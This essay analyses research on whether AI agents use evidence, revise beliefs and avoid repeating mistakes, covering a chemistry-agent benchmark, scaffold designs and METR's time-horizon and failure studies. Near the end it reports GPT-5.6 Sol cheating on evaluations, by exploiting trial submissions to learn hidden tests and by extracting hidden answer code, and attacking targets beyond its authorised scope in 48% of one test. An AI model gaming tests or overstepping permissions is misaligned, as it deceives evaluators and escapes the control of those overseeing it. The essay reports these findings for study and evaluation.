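The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Four of the eight domains are workflows, in which the agent mostly follows an established procedure to simulate materials, build model surfaces for catalysis, train a machine-learning model or operate an atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent has to find out something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to make a molecule, falls in between.

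Each model ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, it writes tool calls in its ordinary text, and in the other, it uses its provider's structured format for them. Both scaffolds keep a simple running history and allow 20 to 40 model calls per task.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, then labelled a sample of the ReAct runs in two passes. It first marked hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements (interpretations of a result) and commitments to an answer, then drew links between them. For example, evidence might inform a judgement, a judgement might contradict a hypothesis, and an old hypothesis might lead to a revised one. A program searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, such as evidence with no link to anything later, which meant the agent had not used it. Human experts reviewed 25 of the runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

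In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra, including one that shows how many hydrogen atoms sit in each kind of position:

1. The agent proposed that the molecule was a certain isopropyl ester.
2. It used a tool to simulate the spectrum of that ester.
3. The simulation gave a signal from six hydrogen atoms at 1.46 on the spectrum's scale. The real sample had a signal from only three, at 1.43.
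4. The agent noted the difference and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester."
5. Two messages later, it wrote that simulations can have errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

A simulation may well misplace a signal slightly, but the structure determines the number of hydrogen atoms. The labels show a judgement that contradicts the hypothesis, with no revised hypothesis after it. The agent read the evidence correctly but, as in the button games, its choice did not match its reasoning.

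### What the headline figures count

| Pattern | Share of labelled runs |
|---|---|
| Beliefs never updated | 71% |
| Evidence not taken up | 68% |
| A hypothesis the agent never tested | 53% |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

A run counts towards the 68% if it contains even one unused piece of evidence, so agents could use most of their evidence and still produce this figure. For example, if an agent sees 12 results and has an independent 9% chance of leaving each one unused, the chance that it leaves at least one unused is 1 − 0.91¹², or 68%.

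The 26% is also a share of all labelled runs, including runs where nothing refuted the agent's hypothesis. Each model's rates give a better estimate.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Beliefs never updated | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

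Claude revised a belief in 41% of its runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. If no run contained both, Claude revised a belief in 41 of every 64 runs that contained either, or 64%. Any overlap would raise that share. The same calculation gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and at least 62% for gpt-oss-120b. These estimates are rough because the labels may include revisions that no refutation prompted. An appendix to the paper gives much lower revision rates, 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, which conflict with the paper's table. The table is probably right, since its three rates average about 25%, close to the overall figure.

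Claude did best on the tasks but had the highest rate of unused evidence. It also tended to make more tool calls, which gave it more results to leave unused. Revision after refutation was most common in Claude's runs, so it is probably a better sign of careful work than a low rate of unused evidence.

The 71% figure has a different weakness, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to update, and an agent can correct a mistake without saying so. In a GPT-4o run that the paper presents as an example of an unchanging belief, the agent mistook a folder for a file that its simulation needed. A later version of its script pointed to a file inside the folder, so the agent had evidently corrected the path. It then blamed the next error on heating the material too fast.

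Human experts' labels give more direct evidence that agents persist with what isn't working. The experts read 773 runs by Claude and GPT-4o, in both scaffolds, and marked 1,465 cases of an agent repeating tool calls without using new information. They marked only 176 cases of an agent recognising a dead end and trying something else.

### Routine results and refutations

An agent can often ignore a result without harm, such as a message confirming that a file was saved. Ignoring a result that refutes the agent's explanation is much more serious, because the explanation is wrong and anything the agent builds on it may be wrong too.

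The labelling rules blur this distinction. Every reply from a tool counts as evidence, and evidence can be linked to a hypothesis, a judgement or a commitment that it informs, but not to the next test. An agent that reads "file saved" and runs the simulation without comment is therefore counted as failing to use evidence. The labelling model was also instructed to leave out uncertain links, which makes more evidence look unused.

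| Type of task | Runs with evidence not taken up |
|---|---|
| Workflows | 82% |
| Planning a synthesis | 66% |
| Finding something hidden | 60% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason the same way whatever the task requires. But agents ignore results most often in workflows, where doing so is most often harmless. The 60% figure is more worrying, although it also mixes routine replies with important findings.

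### How much the scaffold matters

To measure what determines success, the researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. They used the answers to estimate two abilities, K for knowledge and R for reasoning, and fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

log-odds of success = baseline + aK + bR + scaffold effect + tool-description effect + task effects.

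The weights a and b could vary with the task's domain and difficulty. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

This analysis predicts whether an agent completes its task, not whether it revises its beliefs. It compares only two scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. Neither scaffold makes the agent check a hypothesis against its results, so the 1.5% doesn't measure the effect of requiring that check. The paper acknowledges that it covers only minimal scaffolds.

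Even the difference between these two mattered a great deal for one model. The averages below cover all 17 combinations of domain and difficulty.

| Model | Average success: ReAct / tool calling | Building surfaces: ReAct / tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% / 49% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-4o | 22% / 20% | 87% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% / 32% | 0% / 100% |

gpt-oss-120b often produced malformed replies, which probably explains much of its failure in ReAct. The statistical model gives each scaffold one average effect across all three AI models, so it can't represent a scaffold that cripples one of them and slightly helps another. And since the researchers labelled only ReAct runs, the labels for gpt-oss-120b come from the scaffold in which it almost always failed.

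### Starting from part of an earlier run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested what they call an extreme form of scaffolding. They collected successful and failed runs of tasks that an agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They started each new run with part of an old one, either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The system repeated the old tool calls so that the environment matched the history, and the agent continued as if the steps were its own.

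In workflows such as training a machine-learning model, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate. When the agent had to identify molecules or ions, early steps didn't help, and its success rate rose sharply only when it received nearly the whole run. Giving it nearly all of a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less on the molecule and ion tasks, but the rate stayed at 40% or more on the machine-learning task.

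The agents evidently depended heavily on the history they received, as did the models that continued a pattern of planted errors in a running total. But the failed runs may also have been hard to recover from. In the ion task, for example, repeated experiments use up part of a limited sample.

According to the paper, the reasoning faults persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs. The test does not establish this, because it measured whether agents succeeded, not how they handled evidence. Such a run also gives the agent an example of good work but does not make it compare its own hypothesis with each new result.

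### Belief revision when asked directly

Models can usually tell whether a result supports or counts against a hypothesis. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with hypotheses such as "drug D lowers the activity of gene G in cell line C". Each model saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each result stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

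On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after refuting ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones, but the changes were too large. Igoe and colleagues measured this by comparing each change in a model's stated odds with the change that the outcomes justified. A score of 1 is ideal, and a score below 1 means the model overreacted. An untrained Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning scored 0.13. If such a model moves from 50% to 80%, its odds rise fourfold, but the outcomes justify a rise of only 4⁰·¹³, or 1.2 times, to a probability of about 54%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%.

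These models overreact to evidence in this test, so they don't seem to be generally insensitive to it. But the test removes much of what makes an agent's work difficult. It supplies the hypothesis, selects and labels the evidence, and requires the model to respond to each item. An agent in a long run has to recognise by itself that a result bears on something it said ten steps earlier.

Prior knowledge is one reason agents disregard data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the data in ten gene tasks to point to a different answer, but agents often kept the original one. When the gene names were replaced with meaningless labels, the same agents followed the altered data. They could evidently analyse the data but trusted what they already knew about the genes, much as Gemini kept looking for an item from a different version of Pokémon. Agents claimed that the data fully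 supported their answer in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the altered data. So agents may sense that their answer lacks support and give it anyway.

Agents can also fail to work out what a hypothesis predicts. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) points out that audits of agent runs can't locate the source of a reasoning failure unless researchers know which evidence should have been decisive. In its tests, models could interpret the decisive evidence and find it in a full experimental record, but couldn't derive what their candidate hypotheses predicted. Without a prediction, an agent may not notice that a result contradicts its hypothesis. In the isopropyl run, a simulation tool supplied the prediction, and Claude saw the contradiction immediately but later dismissed it.

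### Making agents record and revise hypotheses

If agents have trouble connecting results to earlier claims, a scaffold can require them to make the connection. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a scaffold that stores each hypothesis in a register with the agent's probability that it is true. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below.

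In one study, GPT-5.5 was given open questions about which crystal structure a computer model of atomic forces favours for various compounds. In one case, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It refined the explanation, gave the new version a probability of 0.58, and then lowered that to 0.18.

In three runs with the register, the agent usually recorded a change of belief after gathering evidence. In three runs with an ordinary planning scaffold, 83% of the relevant steps were tests and none were belief updates. Much of this difference follows from the design, because only one agent had a tool for recording beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the conclusions, so their result shows more complete records but not necessarily better science. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5, which could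 mean that the agent judged these hypotheses well at the start or that it didn't test them hard enough.

The register also worked less well with weaker models. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, went further by having the agent write its hypotheses as causal models, with equations that specify how one quantity affects another. The agent keeps about six rival models and repeats the following cycle:

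1. It chooses an experiment for which the rival models predict different results.
2. It records each model's prediction before running the experiment.
3. It compares the predictions with the result and describes what each model got wrong.
4. It revises the models and rejects any revision that conflicts with earlier results.

In one simulated world, the agent first assumed that the force between two objects weakened in proportion to distance. Its predictions were too high at medium distances, so it added a term that weakened the force further. It later made another correction to address errors at short distances, which gave it the right law.

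In tests on 22 such worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, GPT-5.5 succeeded on the first attempt in 7.3% of cases with the ordinary scaffold and 56.4% with the new one. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 1.9% to 38.1%. In a separate task, the share of gene networks that GPT-5.6 Luna recovered exactly rose from 18.5% to 77.0%.

Removing parts of the system showed which ones mattered. The table gives GPT-5.5's average score for explaining the physical laws.

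| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scaffold | 51.6% |
| Full system | 75.1% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |
| One hypothesis at a time | 63.3% |
| Equations revised without the set procedure | 70.7% |

Writing hypotheses in ordinary text brought no benefit. The gains depended on writing them as equations and choosing experiments well, and the procedure for revising the equations added only a few points. This fits the finding that models have trouble deriving predictions, since equations make it much clearer what each hypothesis predicts.

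These gains are evidence against the claim that scaffolds cannot repair the fault, at least if repair means getting the right answer more often. The model stayed the same, and its first-attempt success rate rose almost eightfold. But GPT-5.5 may be no better at revising its beliefs when nothing requires it to, so Ríos-García and colleagues could still be right that improving this would take training. Zhao and colleagues also used newer models and different tasks, all simulated. It remains untested whether their system would help GPT-4o identify ions.

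Other scaffolds have achieved much less. *ULTRADISCOVERY*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), has an agent explore a simulated world after a tutorial that falsely teaches it that every object acts independently. Several objects can actually share a hidden identity and take turns acting. Without hints about this idea, eleven models rejected the taught rule in 46.1% of runs on average, but none proposed the hidden identity.

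Li and colleagues tried three scaffolds with five of the models. One made the agent periodically criticise its own account, another made it list rival explanations and tests that could refute them, and the third evolved a set of candidate explanations. Each added less than half a finding, out of 18 available in the world, and all three gains could be due to chance. The agent did run more tests under the scaffold that required them, and the number of runs in which it never intervened in the world fell from 18 to 5 out of 39.

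Only 11 of the 512 runs in the main test gathered everything needed for any of the three deeper conclusions, and six of those 11 stated the conclusion. Unused evidence was therefore not the main obstacle in this world. The agents also had to invent the idea of a hidden identity before they could test it, whereas the physics worlds involved familiar quantities such as distance. Explaining the idea in advance helped only a little. The agents intervened about three times as often but established only about one more finding.

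## Whether newer models repeat mistakes less

In the cases so far, newer agents have mostly done better than older ones, but the tasks or the scaffold had usually changed along with the model. METR bases its claim that agents have become better at recovering from errors partly on a more direct comparison. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares how an older and a newer model failed on tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

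### Failed runs of GPT-4 and o1

The researchers sampled 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released about a year later. They read each run and gave it a single label.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
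| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The first row covers runs in which the agent kept doing something that made no progress and tried no other approach, such as rerunning a command that kept giving the same error. The second covers runs in which the agent submitted a nonsensical answer or a solution it had not checked, often before looking at all the code or information it needed.

Repetition fell from 39% of failures to 6% for o1. If the two models were equally likely to fail this way, a difference at least this large in o1's favour would occur by chance about once in 500 samples (one-sided Fisher exact test, p = 0.002). With only 32 runs, o1's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. The test accounts only for chance in which runs were sampled, and the two sets of runs also differed in other ways.

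Because o1 solved more tasks, the tasks it failed were harder. This probably makes the decline more impressive, because harder tasks tend to produce more loops, as they did in the Wikipedia game.

The difference in scaffolds is a more serious problem. GPT-4 wrote one command at a time, and its scaffold ran it. In o1's scaffold, called Triframe, the model wrote a plan, then three possible commands based on the plan and three that didn't use it, to make the agent's ideas more varied. It scored all six commands twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest average. To repeat a failed command, o1 had to rate it above the alternatives it had just written, so the scaffold alone could have prevented many loops.

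METR gave o1 a different scaffold because the model seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to feedback from its environment. The low count in the table therefore can't show that o1 itself responded to feedback better than GPT-4 did.

o1 also abandoned eight more runs than GPT-4, and an agent that stops early has fewer chances to repeat anything. If those eight runs had ended in repetition instead, o1's count would have been 10 of 32, close to GPT-4's 12 of 31. Leaving out every abandoned run gives 12 of 23 for GPT-4 and 2 of 16 for o1. That gap is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), but the comparison assumes that the abandoned runs would otherwise have failed in the same mix of ways as the rest.

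Some evidence in the same paper avoids the scaffold problem. METR's contractors read all the runs in five groups of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues report that models became better at recovering from mistakes starting with GPT-4o, which used the same basic scaffold as GPT-4. In one coding task, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file and gave up after many attempts to fix the resulting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also in the basic scaffold, added code in the wrong place and failed several times to fix it with an editing command. It then rewrote the whole file, which worked.

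These are examples, though, and METR chose the groups of tasks because newer models had improved on them, so the contractors were bound to find some kind of progress. The kind they found is still informative, because the models could have improved just by writing better code the first time.

### Time horizons since 2025

METR's main measure of progress is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent has an even chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting the curve

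P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ again turns its input into a number between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), so an agent with a 60-minute horizon has an 80% chance at a 15-minute task and a 20% chance at a four-hour one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15.

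METR estimated o1's time horizon at about 39 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On METR's chart before its November 2026 update, the doubling time was about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but are becoming harder to measure. METR's older set of tasks had become unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks.

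The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

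A longer time horizon is indirect evidence that a model recovers better from mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that got stuck on every failed fix would rarely finish such a task.

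Simple arithmetic shows how much recovery a long task requires. Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability e and recovers from an error with probability r. If a single unrecovered error ruins the task, the chance of finishing n steps is

[1 − e(1 − r)]ⁿ.

An agent that errs in 2% of its steps has to recover from about 97% of its errors to have an even chance at a 1,000-step task. It could also improve its chances by making fewer errors, and the horizon does not distinguish between these two kinds of progress:

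| Agent | Errors per step | Errors it recovers from | Task length with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 50% | 69 steps |
| Makes fewer errors | 1% | 50% | 138 steps |
| Recovers more often | 2% | 75% | 138 steps |

Both improvements double the horizon, but only the agent in the last row handles failure better than before. At least some of the actual progress has come from making fewer errors. According to METR, agents finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go that a person would write and correct in stages.

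The horizon also doesn't measure repetition in successful runs. An agent could send the same failing command 50 times before finding another method and finishing, and METR would record the same success as for an agent that switched methods after the first failure.

The horizon also doesn't explain why an agent fails. METR normally runs each task six times. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails all six runs may lack a skill the task requires, or it may arrive at the same wrong idea in every run. In the second case, starting a new run would help no more than trying again within the same run.

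Cheating complicates the measure further, because METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An agent that cheats this way may avoid repeating a failed action without learning what was wrong with its solution.

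### Tasks with slow or unclear feedback

METR measures time horizons mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check. The agent can often run a test and learn within seconds that its solution is wrong. Kwa and colleagues found that every model they tested had trouble without such feedback. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function and penalized it for each probe.

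The models also made poor use of easily available information. In one task, the agent had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and the researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies the encoding. Counting exact repeats would miss this problem, but it was milder than the sudo run because each failed encoding ruled out one possibility.

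Kwa and colleagues tested whether progress was limited to tidy tasks by scoring each task on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a novel situation. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But from 2023 on, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 points for both the messier and the tidier tasks.

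METR's November 2026 tests included work that depends more on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress in designing tests. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. This rating and the staff's opinion of the designs can both be right if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

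Weak judgement is a different fault from repeating mistakes. An agent that designs a poor test may get no sign that the test is poor until a person reads it, so the agent has had no feedback to learn from. To measure learning, METR would have to give the agent the reviewers' criticism and see whether its second design avoided the faults of the first. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

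Agents also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons on benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google have reported for their internal work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His benchmark figures are estimates based on Epoch's index of model capabilities, not direct measurements by METR.

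Repeated mistakes could explain part of this gap, but so could differences in how each group times its tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. At that rate, a job that takes an employee 12 minutes could take an outsider one to three and a half hours. If OpenAI and Google timed tasks by their own employees, while METR's times come mostly from outsiders, the OpenAI and Google horizons would be much shorter than METR's even for an equally capable agent.

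### Evaluations of the newest models

Recent evaluations of the leading models mostly measure what the models can do and whether they are safe. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) gave it five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One was a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. A good result on a task like this requires many rounds of trial and error, but the result alone does not show how many failed ideas the agent tried twice.

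OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a more closely related test, which checks whether a model exceeds its permissions when faced with a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its public safeguards, attacked something outside its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

This test concerns what an agent does when its permitted methods fail, which is also when loops tend to start. A model that stays within its limits could report that the task is impossible, look for another permitted method, or keep retrying the one that failed. GPT-6 Astra's 0% is compatible with all three. OpenAI could measure how often each occurred by classifying the last part of every run.

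None of these figures measures the rate of loops, failing approaches or false beliefs. The closest to a loop count for recent models comes from the experiments with shortened histories, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra still repeated actions. Compressing the history increased repetition slightly less in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.5, but this comparison does not show how often either model repeats mistakes in general. The progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 in Pokémon is better evidence of improvement within one model family, though it measures how far the agents got in the game, not how often they repeated a mistake.

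### Requirements for measuring the trend

A share of failures, such as the 39% and 6% in METR's table, can be misleading on its own because it also depends on how many other failures there are. In the following made-up example, an older and a newer model each attempt 100 tasks, and the newer one also attempts 100 harder tasks.

| Model and tasks | Failed runs | Failures caused by loops | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
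|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, original tasks | 60 | 12 | 20% | 12% |
| Newer model, original tasks | 10 | 4 | 40% | 4% |
| Newer model, harder tasks | 70 | 14 | 20% | 14% |

On the original tasks, the newer model loops a third as often as the older one, but loops cause twice as large a share of its failures because it avoids most of the other failures. Researchers who compared the older model on the original tasks with the newer model on the harder ones would find that loops cause the same share of failures in both and that the newer model loops slightly more per run. They could then wrongly conclude that nothing had improved.

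METR's table gives repetition as a share of each model's failures. Because o1 failed less often than GPT-4, repetition per run must have fallen by more than the sixfold drop in that share, provided that the sampled runs are typical. It is less clear whether early abandonment became more common per run. Its share of failures rose from 26% to 50%, so its rate per run rose only if o1 failed more than about half as often as GPT-4.

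Such comparisons are much less informative if the tasks change. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. Its estimates of the same models' horizons changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. Loop rates would probably be at least as sensitive to the choice of tasks, because loops depend so much on difficulty. But a fixed set becomes less useful as models solve nearly all of it, so researchers would need to add harder tasks and test some older models on them too.

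Keeping the scaffold fixed is harder. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, which makes sense when the aim is to find out what the model can do. A single scaffold could handicap some models, as ReAct did for gpt-oss-120b in the science tasks. Running each model in both scaffolds would solve this. If METR had also run GPT-4 in Triframe and o1 in the basic scaffold, the four results would have shown how much of the drop in repetition came from the model.

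METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows that models can be compared like for like even on open-ended work. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The design isolates the model's effect on the result, but people worked alongside the agents and could have noticed a failing approach before the agent did. A test of repeated mistakes would therefore have to leave the agents to work alone.

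Even on identical tasks, a falling loop rate could mean that models make fewer errors to begin with, as in the easy puzzles, rather than learn more from feedback. Suppose an older agent has 20 failed actions in a typical run, a newer one has five, and each repeats 10% of them. Repeats fall from 2 to 0.5 per run, although both agents respond to failure in the same way. To separate the two effects, researchers could measure what share of its failed actions an agent repeats, or how often its next attempt after a failure starts from the same wrong assumption. Identifying the assumption requires judgement, so they would also need to apply one written definition to every model and check that different labellers agree.

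METR already does enough runs to detect fairly small changes. If the share of runs with a loop fell from 6% to 3%, researchers would need about 750 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. METR does about 1,000 runs when it evaluates a model, though repeated runs of one task provide less information than runs of different tasks.

Older models can become unavailable. By the time Kwa and colleagues wanted to test GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the original versions were no longer available, so they used the closest substitutes that OpenAI still offered. Saved trajectories would avoid part of this problem, because researchers could apply a new definition of a loop to old runs without needing the model. They would still need the model to test how it behaves in a different scaffold.
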